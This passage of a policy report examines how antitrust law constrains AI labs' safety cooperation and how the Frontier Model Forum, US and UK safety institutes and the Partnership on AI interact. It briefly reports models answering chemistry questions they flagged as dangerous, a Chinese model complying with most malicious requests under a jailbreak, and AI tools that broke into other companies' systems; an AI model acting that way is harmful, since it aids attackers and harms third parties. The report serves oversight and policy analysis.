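Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The subscribers must show that the companies made an agreement, that it restrained competition unreasonably, and that they suffered a loss as a result.

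A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit collects three times the loss. In a hypothetical case, if a slowdown made each of ten million subscriptions worth $1 less per month for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. Because of that risk, a lawyer might prefer that engineers at rival companies not talk at all.

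The agreement is the hardest thing to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each might have had its own reasons for doing so. A complaint needs facts suggesting that companies agreed, not just that they acted alike. If four executives like the same essay, they may just share an opinion. Amodei also asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, which suggests that the labs had not already made a deal.

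*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) offers the plaintiffs a helpful precedent. A cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees, and asked them to impose terms on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that they had discussed it with each other. A public essay inviting rivals to slow down, followed by their public approval, slightly resembles this. But the distributors changed their contracts, while Huamani's account of the complaint doesn't mention any company delaying a model or cancelling a training run.

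There is also some evidence of private contact. Three days before the suit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal. That work gave the companies an opportunity to agree on a slowdown, though Lehane spoke only of cooperation on safety. In a 2015 case about guitar sellers, the appeals court for the region held that attending the same trade association meetings does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. That ruling would help the Forum's members if anyone cited their working groups against them.

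In a separate antitrust case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI. A California judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, which many consumer contracts require. The arbitration ruling may not help people suing OpenAI itself, because OpenAI, not Microsoft, sells the ChatGPT subscriptions.

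### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. If rivals fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, a plaintiff need not show that the agreement harmed the market as a whole, and the companies can't defend themselves by saying the price was fair.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies can then offer a justification, such as a better product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. The process takes years and usually favours the defendants.

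However, the justification has to be about competition, which is a serious problem for AI companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for quality and safety, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

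The best argument for cooperation on AI safety has much the same form. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that competition pushes developers to take less care than they would all prefer, and the July statement about "intense competitive pressure" makes a similar point. A developer that argues this in an antitrust case comes close to admitting that it meant to limit competition. Courts applying the rule of reason are also bad at counting harm to outsiders, and most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the company whose model helped to cause it.

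The companies could instead argue that safety is part of a product's quality, and that customers want models that don't help criminals. This argument is more promising as a defense of a shared safety test than of a slowdown, because a test doesn't deprive customers of anything unless a model fails it.

### Four acts on the scale

No US court has ruled on any of the four acts below in a case about AI safety cooperation, so the judgements in the table are based on cases from other industries.

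| Act | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Weighed by effects, with very little risk | Adding prices, customer lists or release dates |
| Adopting a common test | Weighed by effects, with low risk if the test is voluntary and open to all | Designing it so that one rival's kind of model is bound to fail |
| Agreeing on a threshold for withholding a model | Weighed by effects, with substantial risk | Making it binding, or punishing companies that ignore it |
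| Agreeing to slow development | Possibly illegal in itself, and hard to defend if weighed | Fixing dates, or limits on computing power |

Sharing a vulnerability is the easiest kind of exchange to defend. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information is not illegal in itself, and that its effect on competition depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. AI has few leading developers, which counts against them because a handful of firms can coordinate more easily. But sharing a jailbreak reveals almost nothing about what a company will charge or when it will release its next model.

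An even older case, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), resembles the dispute over copying. Building contractors were ordering the same cement from several makers at a guaranteed price, then keeping the surplus if prices rose. The makers shared details of the contracts to expose this, and the Supreme Court found that sharing information to prevent fraud was lawful. AI companies that compare notes on fraudulent accounts can make the same argument. If they agree to cut off a customer together, however, they could be accused of a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal in itself. This probably explains why the Forum's members felt able to discuss, cautiously, how to identify distillation but not how to counter it.

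A common test carries little risk unless someone abuses it, as happened with a boiler code in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Hydrolevel had a new safety device for boilers. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code, and he helped arrange a reply from the committee's chairman implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it was a non-profit and had gained nothing. In AI, the equivalent might be companies that sell access to closed models writing a safety test that no openly downloadable model could pass.

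A threshold for withholding a model is harder to classify under antitrust law, because every product standard is in part an agreement not to sell certain products. Courts accept such agreements if the standard is based on technical merit and set through a fair procedure. The Forum's biosafety threshold is vague, which makes it hard to audit but probably also keeps it legally safe, since each company remains free to decide for itself. A precise score, with a promise not to release any model above it, would do more for safety but be easier to sue over.

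*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a possible stronger version. When one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work, and the others pause related work once notified. Pausing could be voluntary and depend on public pressure, the developers could agree to it among themselves, they could all use one auditor, or the law could require it. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but named antitrust law as a major obstacle. The risk is greatest in the second and third versions, which depend on an agreement between developers, while a court would have little reason to object to a pause required by statute.

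An agreement simply to slow down is the most exposed to an antitrust challenge. Limiting output is a classic cartel offence, and the number and quality of new models are a kind of output. A judge might hesitate to condemn such an unfamiliar agreement without weighing its effects on competition, but *Professional Engineers* would then rule out much of the defence.

### When companies colluded to hold back safety

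Antitrust authorities have good reason to distrust companies that coordinate in the name of safety. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the country's four largest carmakers and their trade association of agreeing to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their joint work as a way to solve the smog problem faster. They settled without admitting guilt.

European law is even more explicit, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission used it to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. They and Daimler had not fixed prices, but they had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

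In both cases, the authorities accused rivals of agreeing to do less for the public, whereas AI companies say they want to do more. But a shared safety threshold could easily become the most that any member does if every member knew that no other would exceed it.

Article 101 allows restrictive agreements that improve products or promote progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and can be fined if they get it wrong. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined many proposed forms of AI cooperation, mainly under EU law. They found tensions with competition law but thought careful design could reduce them.

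### Protected lobbying, exposed standards

US antitrust law is far more lenient toward lobbying than toward standards. The rule protecting lobbying, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, is named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover attempts to influence legislation, even if the companies' only aim is to destroy a rival. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this to lobbying executive officials. The main exception is for shams, such as baseless lawsuits filed just to burden a competitor.

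*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) established that private standards get no such protection. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, and proposed that the code allow it. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

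The steel makers broke none of the association's rules, and they argued that influencing a code that governments routinely copy amounts to petitioning the government. The Supreme Court disagreed, because nobody had given the association public authority and many of its voters had money at stake. The jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for sales it lost through the code's own effect on the market, and that amount was subject to tripling.

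If the Forum's six members wrote a bill barring any developer from releasing a model above a certain danger score, and together urged Congress to pass it, antitrust law would almost certainly protect them. If they instead adopted the same rule as a Forum standard and followed it, a rival or customer could challenge that agreement in court. By giving up lobbying, the Forum has given up much of the activity that antitrust law protects, while its members still agree on standards without that protection.

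The Forum still petitions government in the constitutional sense, so the contrast is not absolute. Meserole's testimony and the Forum's reply on the AI Action Plan would be protected even though neither counts as lobbying under tax or disclosure law. Under the rule, guidance is no riskier at the Forum than at a trade association, but a larger share of the Forum's work is exposed to antitrust claims.

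The protection also covers only the request to government, not what companies do to add pressure. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The boycott was illegal even though the lawyers were seeking legislation, which the city passed. AI companies that paused together to pressure Congress to act would have the same legal problem.

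### Who wants an exemption

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said the government would not have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver and cited airlines as a precedent for rivals helping each other on safety. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the two sides may have had different activities in mind. Amodei wanted a slower pace, which is among the riskiest things for competitors to agree on under antitrust law. Much of what OpenAI described could be testing and exchanging warnings, which are among the least risky.

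The administration's response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson feared the rules would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, not the narrow one Amodei mentioned. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

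A much more modest proposal, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, got further in Congress. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A source told Bloomberg that the text had gone into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but the headline's "sought" suggests that its place was not assured. The proposal closely matches the Forum's information-sharing agreement but, as described, would not protect an agreement to slow down.

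The Forum itself has asked only for clear guidance on what companies may share under existing law, a request Meserole made in June. Antitrust specialists seem to prefer that to an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts about coordinated slowdowns, and most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited *Professional Engineers* and worried that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse, they would soon hear many others. The Chamber is a business lobby and gave neither names nor numbers, so its article is more useful for the arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

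### Precedents for guidance and exemptions

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished technical data, such as the IP address behind an attack, from information about prices, output and business plans. The agencies could easily write a similar statement about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a specific plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. This can take months, but during the pandemic in 2020 the agencies promised answers within a week.

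Guidance binds only the agencies. It might persuade a judge, but it could not have stopped four subscribers from suing. Amodei's waiver would have the same limits if it came from an agency and not from Congress.

Congress provided firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The act still forbids them to fix prices or swap customer lists. Congress let it lapse in October 2025, revived it in November and then extended it to 30 September 2026, so it protects exchanges after that date only if Congress has renewed it again.

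Even when in force, the act only partly covers AI. A stolen password or a flaw in a company's servers fits its definitions, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen may not, because it doesn't attack a computer system. The act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which could rule out some cases of distillation, though probably not those that involve fraud or bypassing encryption. A new law like the Banks–Schiff proposal would fill these gaps.

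AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, according to Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, written for Law360. At least three existing statutes offer some help:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss, for research ventures that notify the government. It generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would not cover a slowdown.
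- A 2004 law gives similar protection to standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them.
- The Defense Production Act lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

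Of these, only the Defense Production Act might conceivably cover a slowdown, and the President would have to be willing to use it. Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax" days after Amodei's essay.

Trump signed a voluntary accord with the companies on 29 September, eleven days after the suit. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that leaders of all four defendants joined, along with those of Meta and Nvidia. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. A President's signature doesn't protect an otherwise illegal agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which said that federal officials had approved of their scheme to raise petrol prices. But the accord carries little antitrust risk, since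 hiring an auditor doesn't stop a company from competing.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The subscribers suing Anthropic say they object to neither.

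## How the forums work with government safety institutes

Antitrust law leaves rival developers much freer to talk to a government than to make agreements with each other. The officials they talk to about model testing often work for CAISI or UK AISI. Both institutes test companies' models, but neither can force a company to provide one.

### Small institutes with new names

Both institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. UK AISI grew out of a taskforce the British government had given £100 million. In March 2024 Congress allowed the American institute, which is part of NIST, up to $10 million, about three times what the Frontier Model Forum took in during fiscal 2025.

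President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the US government. Donald Trump revoked those requirements on his first day back in office, according to Legis1 (2026), a news service that covers Congress. UK AISI has always relied on companies agreeing to share information.

The British and US governments both renamed their institutes in 2025 and changed what they worked on. In February, British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI officially became the Center for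 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST calls the American institute industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The institute signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Unusually for a safety body, it is now also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

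In March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff presented five focus areas: spreading the use of AI in the US economy, shaping the international environment for American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Only secure deployment is close to the institute's original purpose.

### The consortium and the workshop

The Frontier Model Forum joined the American institute's consortium as a founding member on 8 February 2024. More than 200 organisations took part at the start, including universities and civil society groups. All six of the Forum's current members also joined individually. By 2026 the consortium's stated focus was AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, according to a NIST notice. A group this large is useful for agreeing on terms, but no company would describe a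 dangerous flaw in its own model there.

NIST workshops are smaller and deal with narrower questions. The one on 14 May 2026 was about AI incidents. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) introduced the problem on behalf of NIST and CAISI. They quoted the AI Action Plan, in which the government told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards for responding to incidents. NIST was therefore consulting the companies at the government's request, not because they had pressed to be included.

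The Frontier Model Forum used its slot to present the distinction between sharing, reporting and response that it had published two days earlier. In its slides, it repeated its cautions about accidental reporting duties and short deadlines, and warned against assuming that compulsory reports can replace the ability to respond. These warnings about badly designed rules are sensible, but none of them addresses a company that keeps quiet about an incident, which is the main reason for having such rules.

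Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, gave a more practical talk, judging by the abstract published by NIST (2026). He argued that all four phases in NIST's standard guide, from preparation to the review afterwards, need rethinking when the target is a model or an AI agent. Few government officials have handled enough of these attacks to know this first-hand.

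### What NIST changed after the Forum's comment

The Forum has also sent NIST or the institute four written comments, on the misuse of powerful models (September 2024), chemical and biological models (December 2024), the planned testing standard (September 2025) and the security of AI agents (March 2026). The first offers the best chance to see whether the Forum gets what it asks for, because NIST published drafts before and after it.

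NIST 800-1 contains voluntary guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The institute released the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July. The second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) set 15 March as the deadline for comments, but no final version seems to have followed, so the comparison has to stop at the second draft.

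In its letter, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) praised the first draft and asked for four clarifications.

| What the Forum asked for | What the second draft contains | Did the Forum get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement on whether the guidelines are about "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what other tools already allow | A statement that they apply to marginal risk, and advice to measure it against tools that attackers already have | Yes |
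| An explanation of which outside experts companies should consult about threats, and whether this means scientists in particular | General advice to use "expert opinions" when describing threats | Not in that advice |
| A clearer warning that publishing the details of safety tests can help attackers | Advice that companies may need to limit what they share, for example by telling only national security authorities | Largely |
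| A clearer distinction between a model and the system built around it | Advice to test the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product | In practice, yes |

The first change was smaller than it looks, because NIST had already told developers in the first draft to compare a model with "alternative resources" available to an attacker, including other AI models. The Forum got NIST to agree explicitly that this meant assessing marginal risk, and NIST applied the idea to the whole document in the second draft.

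The term "marginal risk" still matters because of the choice of baseline. Both drafts include existing AI models in the comparison, which leaves room for "risk creep". The Forum did not raise this problem in its letter, but it conceded in a footnote that marginal risk is the wrong measure for some harms, such as bias, where people want to know whether a system is biased at all.

The Forum and NIST ended up close to a compromise on publishing test details. The Forum had suggested that companies disclose some of their test questions and hide the rest, so that outsiders could check the method without future models learning the answers. NIST's second draft recommends documenting "a representative subset" of the test data. It also still calls for a description of each test detailed enough for others to repeat it, which the Forum had been uneasy about.

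The Forum can't take all the credit for these changes. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM launched to promote open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed several changes that matched the group's earlier feedback. US agencies must respond to significant comments when they make binding rules, but not when they write voluntary guidelines, so nobody outside NIST can tell whose comments led to which changes.

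The Forum's requests were moderate compared with those of other groups. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, wanted NIST to tell developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks. The Forum was about to publish its own advice on frameworks, but in this letter it did not ask NIST to recommend them.

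### Direct agreements with the companies

The Forum has no frontier model of its own, so institutes get access to models through agreements with individual developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first such agreements in the United States in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards, and research. They build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to follow the Commerce Secretary's instructions.

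Forum membership is a poor guide to which developers sign testing agreements. xAI has never joined the Forum but has agreed to government testing, while Amazon and Meta are members but are not among these five companies. A legislator who wants to know whether the government can examine a particular model needs to check the developer's own agreement.

### A chemistry test, step by step

CAISI also works with companies that build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, DualChem, which shows what a government institute contributes and what it has to get from others.

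Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then put together DualChem, a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could come from an honest chemist or from someone making a weapon. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model refuses.

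Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent. Scale also found that in most cases the models recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. A high accuracy score shows that a model can answer chemistry questions, but this result suggests that many models lack a sensible rule for when to answer them. Like the Virology Capabilities Test, DualChem can't show how much a model would help a novice in a real laboratory.

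The Forum's unpublished guidance on dual-use requests deals with the same problem, and the companies' engineers may well have learned more from it than they will from DualChem. The public learned nothing from the guidance, but anyone can now read DualChem's finding that frontier models tend to answer questions they have themselves identified as risky.

The test was also fairly independent of the developers, since the government picked the subject and Scale, which built the test, kept the questions out of circulation. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that governments need their own tests because models learn the ones that circulate widely. But Meta, a member of the Forum, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025. Scale also stands to profit if governments decide they need more tests, and Fenkell offered to build them "over and over again" in other fields.

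### Publication and secret knowledge

An institute can publish test results for a named company's model. The Forum has not done this, judging by the titles on its publications list. When Meserole wanted to show Congress how good models had become at hacking, he cited UK AISI's April 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which a version of the model solved a "cyber range", a practice network the institute had built for simulated attacks. This evidence was more convincing from UK AISI than it would have been from OpenAI or from the Forum, which OpenAI helps to fund.

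Several of CAISI's most detailed published assessments are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI can test these without permission because their developers let anyone download them. In September 2025, for example, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. This finding is useful, but American companies were also happy to see it published. An equally critical report on a model from a company whose cooperation CAISI needs would be a better test of its independence.

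Governments also know things about weapons that they will not tell companies. A developer can hire a chemist to judge whether a model's answer is correct, but that chemist may not know at which step real weapons programmes have failed. In the second draft of its misuse guidelines, NIST said that such information "may be closely guarded" and that developers may have no access to people who know it. CAISI can draw on the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies for this knowledge, although the evaluations it leads are unclassified.

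### What happens when a company says no

All of this depends on access, which companies provide voluntarily. An institute needs the model early enough for its findings to affect the release, and preferably a version without safeguards, so it can test what an attacker could do after removing them. It also needs engineers who can explain how the model works.

That arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which drew on a Politico report. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". Anthropic did not submit its model to UK AISI, for the second time in a month.

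In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), called this a softer stance on international safety work. UK AISI could therefore expect to see models early again, but only because the administration had reversed its position. Despite its better funding and stronger researchers, UK AISI had no way to insist on early access.

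### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for giving the US government early access to frontier models. The order directed the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense Departments to develop the system, along with a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. CAISI had been running unclassified tests of these abilities for some time, but the order gave the leading roles to other parts of the government.

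The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the two stages of the process. First, security officials decide whether a model's hacking abilities exceed a secret threshold. If so, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before the public. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September.

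Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's paper, objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. The order also contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. At the June hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned of a "tiered regime" in which companies on good terms with the administration get the best security tools and others don't.

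That worry looked less hypothetical in July, when CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases, according to ChinaTechNews's copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But a company can find it hard to refuse a formally voluntary request for access when the government is also a customer and can make trouble for it in other ways.

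The administration settled the details of the hacking tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Five weeks later the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

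Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents anyway, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 9 October the new body said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding requirements and that his position seemed to be shifting. Congress had passed no law on the matter,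 so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused to report.

### Do the forums inform the institutes or steer them?

On a favourable view, the Forum supplies knowledge that small public bodies lack. Developers see attempts to misuse their models every day, while an institute learns only what they tell it. Six companies that have debated how to run a biological test can save much time for an institute whose budget is a few million dollars. The Forum's request about models and systems is an example. Testers need to examine the product to tell whether its safeguards work, and also the bare model to tell what a thief who stole it would have.

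But the Forum passes on what its members agree about, and an institute may learn more from their disagreements. If one company uses a stricter baseline than the other five, CAISI can learn this by talking to that company, but a consensus document might never mention it. Institutes can also get expertise from outside industry. UK AISI built its own cyber range. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should check the government's standards, because they already have security clearances and don't depend on developers' money. The need for expertise is therefore also an argument for increasing CAISI's budget.

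Critics of such arrangements worry more that a developers' forum can influence which questions officials ask, even if it leaves every decision to the government. The May workshop supports this worry, since a listener would have left with a list of ways compulsory reporting can go wrong. Meserole's advice to Congress to build on existing voluntary channels also supports it. Each voluntary agreement also makes a binding law look a little less necessary. The subcommittee's Republican chairman called the June order appropriate, while Democrats on the panel thought a voluntary system dangerously inadequate. One of them suggested it might be made compulsory.

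There is much less evidence that the Forum has weakened anybody's powers. Trump abolished the Biden reporting rules in January 2025, but he disliked binding requirements and did not need a small non-profit to persuade him. The Forum's warnings in May did not stop the administration from demanding incident reports in October. Two companies' admissions that their own tools had broken into other firms probably did more to change officials' minds than any presentation.

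The Forum's influence is easier to see in definitions. It asked NIST to adopt the language of marginal risk, and NIST did. It may soon have another chance to influence a definition, because NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the help that a model gives its user. The Forum's members have never agreed on how much uplift is "significant". A government document that settled the question would make their thresholds much easier to check, so a document that left it to each developer's judgement would suit them better.

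Anyone will be able to compare that draft with the Forum's comment, as with the misuse guidelines. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the classified tests at a meeting on 4 August. The public cannot make a similar comparison for those tests, because neither the framework nor any requests the companies made at the meeting have been published.

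## Two forums built differently: the Partnership on AI and China's AI Industry Alliance

Six companies control the Frontier Model Forum, and they never appointed the outside advisers they promised in 2023. Two older bodies are run differently. The Partnership on AI, a US non-profit, divides its board equally between companies and other organisations, while a state think tank runs the secretariat of China's AI Industry Alliance. Their records help show whether outside directors or official backing would make a forum's guidance stricter, more specific or more widely followed. The comparison is rough because the three bodies also differ in age, country and subject.

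### Half the seats for outsiders

When Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, they said it did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies" (Fortune, 2016). Apple joined soon after.

Six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy joined the Partnership on AI's board in 2017. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profits. The board approves the overall strategy and every new partner, but directors may not decide what a particular project concludes, even if the findings would hurt the founding companies' profits.

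The Partnership on AI's *Annual report 24* (2025) reported 128 partner organisations in 16 countries. They include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the BBC and UNICEF. All of the Forum's six members except Anthropic are also partners. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, has served on both boards.

Companies supplied 53 percent of the Partnership's income in 2025 and philanthropists 47 percent, according to *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The Partnership's revenue in 2024 was $9.0 million, about three times what the Forum took in during fiscal 2025. The Partnership treats its main corporate gifts as general support, so a company can't use them to fund a particular study. This protects individual projects better than the organisation itself, since companies that dislike its work can stop giving.

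In December 2024 the Partnership and Microsoft launched a fund for a new group of AI experts, according to announcements on the Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page. In October 2025 the Partnership set up the SAIGE Council, a standing body of researchers who advise on the rigour and independence of its work. Microsoft may have helped to fund this council, which would be awkward for a body that advises on independence.

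### A charity that takes positions

The Partnership is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whereas the Forum is a business league. A charity may not support election candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. A charity can choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending instead of that vague test, and for one of the Partnership's size the limit would be more than $500,000 a year. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, has no Schedule C, the form on which charities report lobbying, so the Partnership reported none for that year.

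As a charity, the Partnership can generally send Congress an analysis of a pending bill without lobbying, provided that the analysis sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not directly urge anyone to act on the bill. The analysis can even reach a conclusion about the bill. If the Forum, a business league, sent the same analysis, it would be lobbying under the tax rules that apply to its members' dues.

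The Partnership on AI said in an older page, its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that it was not a lobbying organisation but hoped to be "a resource to policymakers". It has gone further in practice, urging governments to create special visas for AI researchers and opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. In November 2024 it offered its own guidance as a model for European rules in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, and in February 2026 it called on policymakers to protect privacy rights. These are attempts to influence policy, and the Partnership makes them more openly than the Forum does.

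### Why Access Now resigned

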